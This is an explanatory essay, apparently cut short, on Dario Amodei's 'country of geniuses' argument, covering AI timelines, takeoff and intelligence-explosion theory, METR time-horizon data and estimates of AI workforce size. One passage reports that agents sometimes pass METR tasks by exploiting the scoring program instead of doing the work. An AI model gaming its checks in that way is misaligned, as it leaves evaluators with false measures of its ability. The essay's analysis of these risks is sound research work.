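# The "country of geniuses" argument: could AI advance too fast for society to respond?

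## What does the "country of geniuses" argument claim?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for a kind of AI system that he thinks could exist within a few years. He means millions of copies of one program, each better than leading human experts at most intellectual work and working many times faster than a person. The argument associated with the phrase is that such systems would help build their own successors and quickly change the world outside the datacenter, both before governments and companies could respond. By the time anyone acted on a serious failure, it would be too late to correct it.

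Most of this argument comes from Amodei's essays, although he does not accept the bleakest form of the conclusion. The rest comes from older writing on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

### Amodei's definition of powerful AI

The phrase "country of geniuses" dates from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes the good that AI might do. It summarizes his six-property definition of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype. In January 2026, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the definition almost word for word as the starting point for a discussion of AI's dangers.

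The first requirement is intelligence, by which he means general problem-solving ability. He concedes in a footnote that researchers dispute whether this is one thing or several. The system has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and producing difficult software from scratch. Meeting this standard across so many fields is harder than achieving any single feat. In late November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude, together with Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In the same issue he called AI systems remarkably bad at writing. If both claims are right, AI has proved an unsolved theorem but is still far from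 writing an extremely good novel.

The system can also use everything a person working at a computer can use, including text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions more skillfully than the most capable humans. It has no body, but it can operate robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer, and Amodei thinks that in theory it could design new ones for itself.

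The system Amodei describes also works independently. Someone can give it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it does the work as a good employee would, asking for clarification where necessary. Amodei does not say whether he means weeks of the system's time or of a person's. At a hundred times human speed, the system would do almost two years of a person's work in a week.

The next property is that many copies of the model can run at once, which is why the phrase refers to a "country" of geniuses. Developers use "compute", the hardware and processing time that AI work requires, both to train a model and to run it. In training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, using enormous amounts of data, until the results improve. This occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. Running the model means applying the finished numbers to a question or task, and each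 copy needs only a small part of the cluster. When training ends, the developer can therefore use the same chips to run many copies. Amodei estimates that clusters of the size projected for about 2027 could run millions of them.

Amodei estimates that the copies of the AI would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases this on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. Larger models run more slowly and better chips run them faster, and he says the two effects had roughly cancelled out so far. He adds that the copies may be slowed by having to wait for the physical world or other software.

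Finally, the copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

These numbers have changed as they have been repeated. In January 2026 Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, to show how a national security adviser might see the matter. The headline of *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented this as a forecast about every AI cluster. The definition itself specifies only "millions". Amodei is also imprecise about speed. In the passage about the 50 million, he writes that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, but then gives the country ten mental actions for each one of ours.

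### The dates, and how sure he is

In October 2024, Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic wrote that it would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Anthropic compared this arrival to a new state appearing on the global stage, and so used the phrase "country of geniuses" to discuss geopolitics rather than the benefits of AI.

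In the January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, but could also be considerably further out. His working assumption was that there is a decent chance it arrives in one to two years and a very strong chance it arrives in the next few. He gave the same one to two years in a podcast interview that February (Fortune, 2026) and used the phrase again that month at the AI summit in India (Kankar, 2026). By June 2026 he had made the estimate conditional, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws continue for another year or two. Scaling laws are the observed pattern that AI systems improve predictably as developers give them more compute and training.

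He argues for these dates mostly by extrapolation. He and his co-founders were among the first to track the scaling laws, and he sees AI's abilities rising smoothly even as public opinion swings. He recalls that AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years before the January essay, and says some of the strongest engineers he knows now hand it nearly all their coding. If this exponential improvement continues, which he grants is not certain, he concludes that AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

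Amodei's estimates have moved later. "One to two years" first pointed to 2026, and in the June 2026 version it points to 2027 or 2028. This counts only partly against him, since he always offered the early date as a possibility and Anthropic's outer limit of 2030 still lies ahead. But it shows that the short forecasts are imprecise. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, which is as long as the forecast itself. According to a secondhand summary of the same interview, *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, he gives a 90 percent chance of arrival within a decade, a much safer claim than the one in the headlines. Other heads of AI laboratories have named later dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for example, expected AGI to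 start emerging between 2030 and 2035, according to a list of forecasts kept by Lockwood.

Amodei also writes in the January essay that nothing in it is meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood". He says that AI may advance far more slowly than he imagines, and that some or all of the risks may never appear even if it advances quickly.

### The argument in steps

Amodei never sets out his case as a formal argument. Taken apart, and pushed to the conclusion that worries people most, it looks like this:

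1. AI that meets the definition could arrive within a few years.
2. Once one such system exists, its developer can run millions of copies at many times human speed.
3. The copies will speed up AI research, and so bring still more capable systems sooner.
4. Their work will change the world outside the datacenter quickly.
5. Governments, companies and the public notice, decide and act more slowly than that.
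6. Therefore, if something goes seriously wrong, nobody will be able to correct it in time.

Amodei holds the claims about arrival, copying, AI research and slow institutions roughly as stated here. He holds the fourth claim only with qualifications, and he does not draw the conclusion, because he thinks that decisive and careful action can overcome the risks and that the odds are good. The conclusion also applies only "if something goes seriously wrong". Speed alone does not cause harm, so a separate argument is needed to show what the failure would be. Amodei divides that argument into five kinds of risk.

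Each premise can fail while the others hold, with different effects on the argument. If expert-level AI is still decades away (premise 1), the conclusion loses its urgency even if everything else is true, because institutions that need ten years to prepare would have them. If the system arrives on schedule but costs so much to run that its developer can afford only a few thousand copies (premise 2), the result would be closer to a very good research institute than to a country. The forecasts of faster AI research and of rapid change outside it both depend on a much larger workforce.

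The claim about AI research (premise 3) is the most dramatic of the five, but the conclusion can hold without it. Expert-level AI systems would still amount to a country of geniuses if they never improved on themselves. Without premise 3, there would be no reason to expect a second jump, within months, from expert level to something far beyond it.

If the outside world changes slowly however intelligent the AI is (premise 4), because experiments take time and factories take years to build, then forecasts of a sudden economic or military transformation fail, and institutions have more time to respond. Harm that spreads through computer networks may be an exception, since it doesn't require a factory. The claim that institutions are slow (premise 5) is relative to the speed of AI, so it fails if governments become quicker or decide in advance what they will do, or if AI turns out to be slower.

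If each of the five premises has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. That is a useful caution against accepting the whole argument, but a poor estimate of the risk, because the premises are connected (faster AI research would make quick effects elsewhere more likely) and a disaster does not require all five to be true.

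### Self-improvement and takeoff

The idea behind the premise about AI research dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published an essay about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Writers on AI now use the term for AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. The process that would drive it, in which AI systems build better successors that do the same, is called "recursive self-improvement".

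Good's inference has a gap, because the fact that each machine can design a better one doesn't determine how much better it will be or how long the design will take. Progress could level off if each generation gained half as much as the one before, since the total gain would never exceed twice the first. It could also grow without limit within a short, finite period if each generation gained the same amount in half the time the previous one took.

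Amodei's emphasis on this point has changed. In a 2024 footnote, he expected powerful AI to help create even more powerful AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine because factors other than intelligence would come to limit the results. In January 2026, he wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that one generation of AI might build the next autonomously within one to two years. Both statements can be true, because he was mostly concerned with scientific progress outside AI in the footnote and with the pace of AI's own improvement in the later passage.

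The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguished three speeds of takeoff, which the research group AI Impacts summarises. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Amodei rejects a fast takeoff, in which superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments takes time. He finds it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. The labels have since shifted, and people now often call a takeoff fast if it lasts months or less and slow if it lasts years or decades.

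Paul Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, replaced the adjectives with a test. Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. AI Impacts quotes a fuller version, in which an eight-year doubling likewise comes before a two-year doubling. The word "slow" is misleading here, as a little arithmetic makes plain. An economy that doubles in *T* years grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year:

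| World output doubles in | Growth per year | Place in Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|
| about 23 years | 3% | roughly the pace of recent decades |
| 8 years | 9% | comes before any two-year doubling |
| 4 years | 19% | comes before any one-year doubling |
| 2 years | 41% | comes after an eight-year doubling |
| 1 year | 100% | comes after a four-year doubling |

Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with a takeoff of days or weeks. In his scenario, the world economy grows for four years at nearly twice the rate of China's boom decades, which averaged about 10 percent a year, and then grows even faster.

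Christiano thinks the disagreement is mostly about what happens before powerful AI exists. He expects weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then, and he thinks believers in a fast takeoff doubt this. This matters more to the "country of geniuses" argument than whether the takeoff is called fast or slow. If he is right, several years of obvious growth would precede the most dangerous systems, giving institutions both a warning and a reason to act. If weaker systems change little, institutions may see no unmistakable sign until the powerful system arrives.

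### Three speeds

Christiano's test measures output, but other things could also change quickly. Much of the dispute about takeoff conflates how fast AI systems gain ability, how fast they change the world, and how fast institutions react. Even the word "takeoff" can refer to either AI's ability or its effect on the world. Bostrom asked how long machines would need to get from human-level to far greater intelligence, while AI Impacts describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one.

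The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI's abilities can grow steadily while their effect on the economy arrives suddenly. As an invented example, suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of the world economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total output grows by about 4 percent in the first year, which few people would notice, then by 12 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third. AI grew at the same rate throughout, but by the third year it was a large enough share of the economy for its growth to show in the total. Someone who watched only the growth statistics would have concluded after the first year that AI hardly mattered.

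The reverse can also happen, and Amodei expects some of it. He writes that even if powerful AI is technically one to two years away, many of its social consequences may take a few years longer. This is why he predicts AI more capable than everyone in one to two years, but the disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five. He applies the same distinction to Anthropic's spending. Asked in the February interview why the company does not spend more aggressively on computing, he said he was less sure when the revenue would follow than when the technology would arrive, and Fortune reported his view that even a slight miscalculation could sink the firm. According to another Fortune article (2026), he has been largely accurate about when certain AI abilities would arrive but less reliable about their impact.

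So slow productivity growth is weak evidence that AI has stopped improving, and we can't conclude much about imminent economic change from a record score on a reasoning test. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe needs separate evidence about AI's progress and about its economic effects.

In the June 2026 essay, Amodei compares institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses. He grants that governments often have good reasons to be slow, because they hold grave powers and should rarely use them in haste. He estimates that even the steps policymakers had begun to take by then were at least a year behind the technology.

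Slow institutions can also delay AI's effects. In the same essay, Amodei complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and he fears that a surge of AI-designed medicines would overload the system. For technologies of this kind, he worries more that regulators will hold back progress than that they will miss a danger. Where a change needs a permit, a trial or a vote, the claim that AI's effects will arrive quickly is therefore in tension with the claim that institutions are slow. The two claims are most compatible where AI can act without anyone's permission, as in an attack on computer networks or research inside an AI company's own datacenter.

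## How soon could AI match leading experts?

Amodei bases his short timeline on how smooth past progress has been. In the February 2026 interview with Patel, he said AI models had advanced from the level of a bright high-school student to that of a bright college student, and had then begun to do doctoral and professional work, with programming furthest ahead. He attributes this progress to a few factors, chiefly computing power, the amount and variety of training data, the length of training, and a training goal that still works as the other factors grow. He thinks clever new methods matter much less, so he expects progress to continue as long as companies can keep scaling up training.

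He says the pattern holds in both main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns by predicting text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a scoring process rewards successful attempts. Scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of points. This regularity is good evidence that the next increase will help, but it doesn't show how many more increases today's models would need to match a Nobel laureate.

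Amodei's confidence depends on the task. He sees a 10 percent chance that the "country of geniuses" takes longer than a decade. About half of that comes from upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the rest from the possibility that AI never fully masters work whose results are hard to check. His examples of such work are planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. He expects AI to handle whole projects within one or two years in programming, where code can be tested by running it. His definition of powerful AI includes writing extremely good novels and doing Nobel-level biology, so his short forecast depends partly on the kind of work he is least sure about.

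### Measuring AI in hours of human work

The best-known check on this claim of smooth progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a small nonprofit in Berkeley. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart as an obsession among AI researchers and investors. The chart tracks each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take to do the work.

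METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR starts with more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as:

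*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β describes how steeply *P* falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *P* equals one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

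The table combines values from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the Opus 4.5 figure from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the latest entry on METR's page.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
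| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | on the chart since May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, it released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year (METR, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

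These rates differ partly because they cover different years and partly because a few recent models strongly affect them. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, the horizon in the table grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. But as Cotra notes, METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be 4.7 months at the bottom of that interval and 2.1 months at the top, so the acceleration could be modest or dramatic depending on this one measurement.

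### From hours to months

Suppose that the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview. It would then have to double 3.4 times to reach a working month, which is about 167 hours, and 7 times to reach a working year, which is about 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Month-long task | Year-long task |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (March 2027) | 20 months (January 2028) |
| four months | 13 to 14 months (June 2027) | 28 months (September 2028) |
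| seven months | 24 months (May 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) do a similar calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They extend the recent trend, a doubling about every three months, and conclude that by mid-2028 AI systems will complete tasks that take an expert several months. This forecast is less aggressive than it sounds, because at 89 days per doubling, a three-month task would fall within the horizon around July 2027, a year earlier.

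The 16-hour start is a lower bound, and METR warns that its existing tasks can't reliably measure anything above that level. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, slightly more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month. Every date in the table would be two doubling times earlier if the true starting value was 64 hours, or one doubling time later if it was 8 hours.

A month-long horizon would also fall well short of a country of geniuses. METR compares AI with competent professionals who are new to the project, much like freelancers or recent hires. An agent that succeeds at half of the tasks that take these professionals a month might meet Amodei's requirement for independent work, but that would be little evidence that it is smarter than a Nobel laureate.

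### Reasons to distrust the extrapolation

The test contains few long tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Errors in those times tend to inflate the horizons of the best models. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the 50 percent horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent.

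The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as people ordinarily differ, the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates above by three and a half to eight months. He could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

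Other critics doubt that the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that premise flawed in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), although he praised the care that went into the tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the relationship on 228 tasks and 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones, while elsewhere difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This suggests that much of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 overstates AI's progress. The finding applies less to the later climb from 40 minutes to 12 hours, which lies above the 2-to-30-minute range.

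A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for an expert. In the formula above, the 80 percent horizon equals *h* divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent has a 4-hour horizon at 80 percent and a 10-minute horizon at 99 percent. METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so a higher standard would delay the dates without stopping the trend. If β is 1, requiring 80 percent instead of 50 would delay them by two doublings, or between six and fourteen months.

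The scores also depend on how METR treats cheating. An agent can sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR uses software and human reviewers to try to find these cases, and rescores the runs. For example, an agent might pass six of ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, two of them by cheating. If METR accepts all six, the success rate is 60 percent and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. If it counts the two as failures, the rate is 40 percent and the horizon is shorter than 16 hours.

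The most serious objection is that the test tasks differ from real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He draws on METR's own list of differences. Its tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalize mistakes. METR accepts much of this, and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result.

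OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit the type of curve METR uses, we can estimate the 50 percent horizon, which is the task length at which agents succeed half the time. It grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach month-long tasks in about May 2029 and year-long ones in late 2030.

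The same curves give an 80 percent horizon of only 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These estimates are fragile because each curve has only two points and the 80 percent values lie well outside them. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. But the estimates agree in direction with Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which finds that at 80 percent success OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than forecasts implied. Naam adds that data from inside Google also contradict the forecasts, and that the gap is widening every month. The agents have become much more useful to someone who can check their work and discard the failures, but they have made less progress towards work that nobody needs to check.

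Finally, the trend may not continue at the same rate. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have recently been able to increase reinforcement learning very quickly because it began as a small share of their computing. Once it takes up a large share, it can't grow much faster than the total. Growth could also speed up if AI does more of the research.

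### Results at the level of experts

METR measures AI against ordinary professionals, so evidence of Nobel-level ability has to come from elsewhere. The most striking examples are in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that thezvi credits to Claude and Levent Alpoge is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He writes that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that AI also helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years.

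Both reports come from commentators on AI, not from mathematicians who refereed the work. A computer check removes most doubts about a proof's logic, but people still need to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. A result with a human co-author also doesn't show what the model could have done alone. Still, a correct proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be far harder than anything in METR's tests. It would show that a model can contribute to work at the top of a field before it can reliably do engineering tasks that take a person an afternoon.

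The evidence from AI research is more mixed. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that autonomously produced better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did. They also describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer. However, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgment, planning experiments and producing reliable results.

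METR tested judgment more directly in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which extended its measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, although they continued to improve exponentially at some other tasks.

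This matters for Amodei's forecast because reinforcement learning works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Patel objected that people improve at both checkable and uncheckable work, so separating the two suggests that the models don't generalize as people do. Amodei replied that skills already carry over substantially from one to the other. METR's results are compatible with some carry-over, but they give little support to the idea that a model that is world-class at mathematics will soon have equally good judgment about what to research.

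### What the forecasts are forecasting

Published forecasts run from 2027 to 2050, but they don't all concern the same event. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project and led work on the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an intelligence explosion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, 2026). Both events require great ability in AI research, but not in biology or fiction.

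Other forecasts are about AI with a broader range of abilities. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about "weakly general AI" and a harder one about the "first general AI system", which must also show physical skill by assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Within any one field, this is an easier standard than Amodei's. But his definition covers only "most relevant fields", while the institute's date depends on the last occupation in which AI meets the standard.

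| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Clark | AI builds its successor alone | about 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Amodei | country of geniuses | 90% within ten years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

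Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI could automate AI research in 2028 and still fail the institute's test years later because one occupation depended on judgment that nobody had found a way to train. Automating AI research may matter more to the "country of geniuses" argument than passing the test, if the automated research quickly produces the missing abilities.

The institute's median year of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Its experts gave that a median chance of 80 percent, so the median without this assumption would be later still. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

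People much closer to the measurements have also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, it had risen from 5 hours to 12, which was more than half the growth she expected, measured in doublings. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo saying in November that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all", following a METR report that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. The magazine found that even among people who fear such an outcome, most thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

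The best-known sceptics mostly dispute the method and don't offer a date of their own. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, horizons could keep growing on software tasks, but general expertise would require a different approach. The mathematical results are evidence against the view that such models could never contribute to original work. They don't refute LeCun's claim, which is about intelligence in general, or address Marcus's complaint about the chart.

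## How large would the workforce of AI copies be?

A trained model is a very large file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy. Adding another expert-level AI system therefore requires only enough chips to run it, whereas a human expert takes decades to raise and educate. The size of the "country" depends on how much computing a developer's chips can do in a day and how much computing it takes to match a person's day of work.

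Researchers measure both quantities in tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. A token is either a short word or a piece of a longer one, and averages about three-quarters of an English word. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and while it works through a problem it also generates tokens that the user may never see.

### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues do the calculation for a single company in the supplement to their September 2026 paper. They estimate that OpenAI has enough chips for running models to generate about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. For a researcher's day they use results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, on which models generated an average of 5 × 10^5 (half a million) tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing one by the other gives the workforce:

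10^13 tokens a day ÷ 5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day = 2 × 10^7 researchers

The estimated AI workforce is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a tenfold error either way in the tokens per researcher-day. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

The half-million figure measures how much the models wrote in a day's run, and they may not have finished the work a good researcher would have. So 20 million is an estimate of how many experts OpenAI could run if expert-level AI existed.

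Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a lower figure of 7 million in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It estimated the supply of tokens in two ways that agree fairly well. OpenAI's hardware could generate 10 to 100 trillion a day, and its customers seemed to be using about 20 trillion. These estimates also imply that the capacity isn't idle, so a company that used it all for research would have to turn away its paying users.

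Converting tokens into people is much less certain. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, a day's thought comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

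Chan and colleagues took their method from Epoch, so the rough agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that either is right. An older method compares OpenAI's chips with the computing power of the human brain and gives only about 100,000 workers, too few for Amodei's "millions". That figure is also uncertain, because nobody knows how much computation a brain does.

### If experts cost more to run

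Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level system will cost about as much to run as today's systems, and the result depends heavily on this. The cost could be higher if the model is larger and needs more computation for each token, or if hard problems take more tokens of reasoning. The workforce would shrink in proportion:

| Running cost compared with today's | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
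| the same | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million |
| 10 times higher | 2 million | 200,000 to 20 million |
| 100 times higher | 200,000 | 20,000 to 2 million |

Even 200,000 expert researchers would far outnumber the people now doing this work. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, and not all of them are researchers. Epoch also calculates that GPT-5 can do some hour-long software engineering tasks for $1 to $10, while an engineer might earn $50 to $100 for the same work. But if the AI cost a hundred times more, each task would cost $100 to $1,000. An AI developer might pay that for exceptional research, but few customers would pay it for routine programming.

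High costs might not last long. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a tenfold cost disadvantage would disappear in 11 months and a hundredfold one in less than two years. The 13-fold figure comes from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and open-ended research may not get cheaper as quickly. The supply of chips is growing too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

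The first expert-level systems might therefore number in the hundreds of thousands and grow to many millions over the next couple of years. Institutions would then have somewhat longer to react than if the whole country appeared at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains in running AI to population growth, because the same chips can then support more AI researchers, who may find further gains.

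### Number against speed

Amodei's definition includes millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and both the number of copies and their speed draw on the same supply of tokens. A copy that does ten days of a researcher's work in one day uses as many tokens that day as a copy working at human pace uses in ten. The supply for 20 million researcher-equivalents could support 20 million copies at human pace, 2 million at ten times that pace, or 200,000 at a hundred times. Multiplying the 20 million by ten to account for AI's speed would count the same tokens twice.

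This makes it hard to compare the estimate with the 50 million geniuses in Amodei's January 2026 essay. If the 50 million figure already includes their tenfold speed advantage, it is 2.5 times the central estimate and well within the range. If it doesn't, they would do the work of 500 million people, 25 times the central estimate and well above the range. If OpenAI's supply of tokens tripled every year, in line with its spending on compute, it would be enough to match 50 million people in about ten months and 500 million in almost three years.

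High speed may also be harder to achieve than Amodei's example of a page written in 20 seconds suggests, because a model writes a great many pages on the way to a research result. Writing a 500-word page in 20 seconds means generating 33 tokens a second. At this rate, a copy needs a little over four hours to generate the half-million tokens that Chan and colleagues count as a researcher's day. It would work about twice as fast as a person hour for hour, or nearly six times as fast over a full day, because it can run for all 24 hours. To work ten times faster than a person hour for hour, it would have to generate about 170 tokens a second.

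Speed and number are useful for different things. A thousand copies can try a thousand separate ideas at once, but they can't make a single chain of reasoning a thousand times shorter. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on how human effort scales when people work with AI, argues that new insights come one after another, so more copies don't help produce them. In its account, a system that thinks a hundred times faster could fit a year of insights into a few days. The claim that more copies don't help seems too strong, since rival groups of scientists often pursue different ideas at the same time. Amodei thinks many major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, don't depend on one another and that researchers could work on them in parallel.

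### From headcount to research

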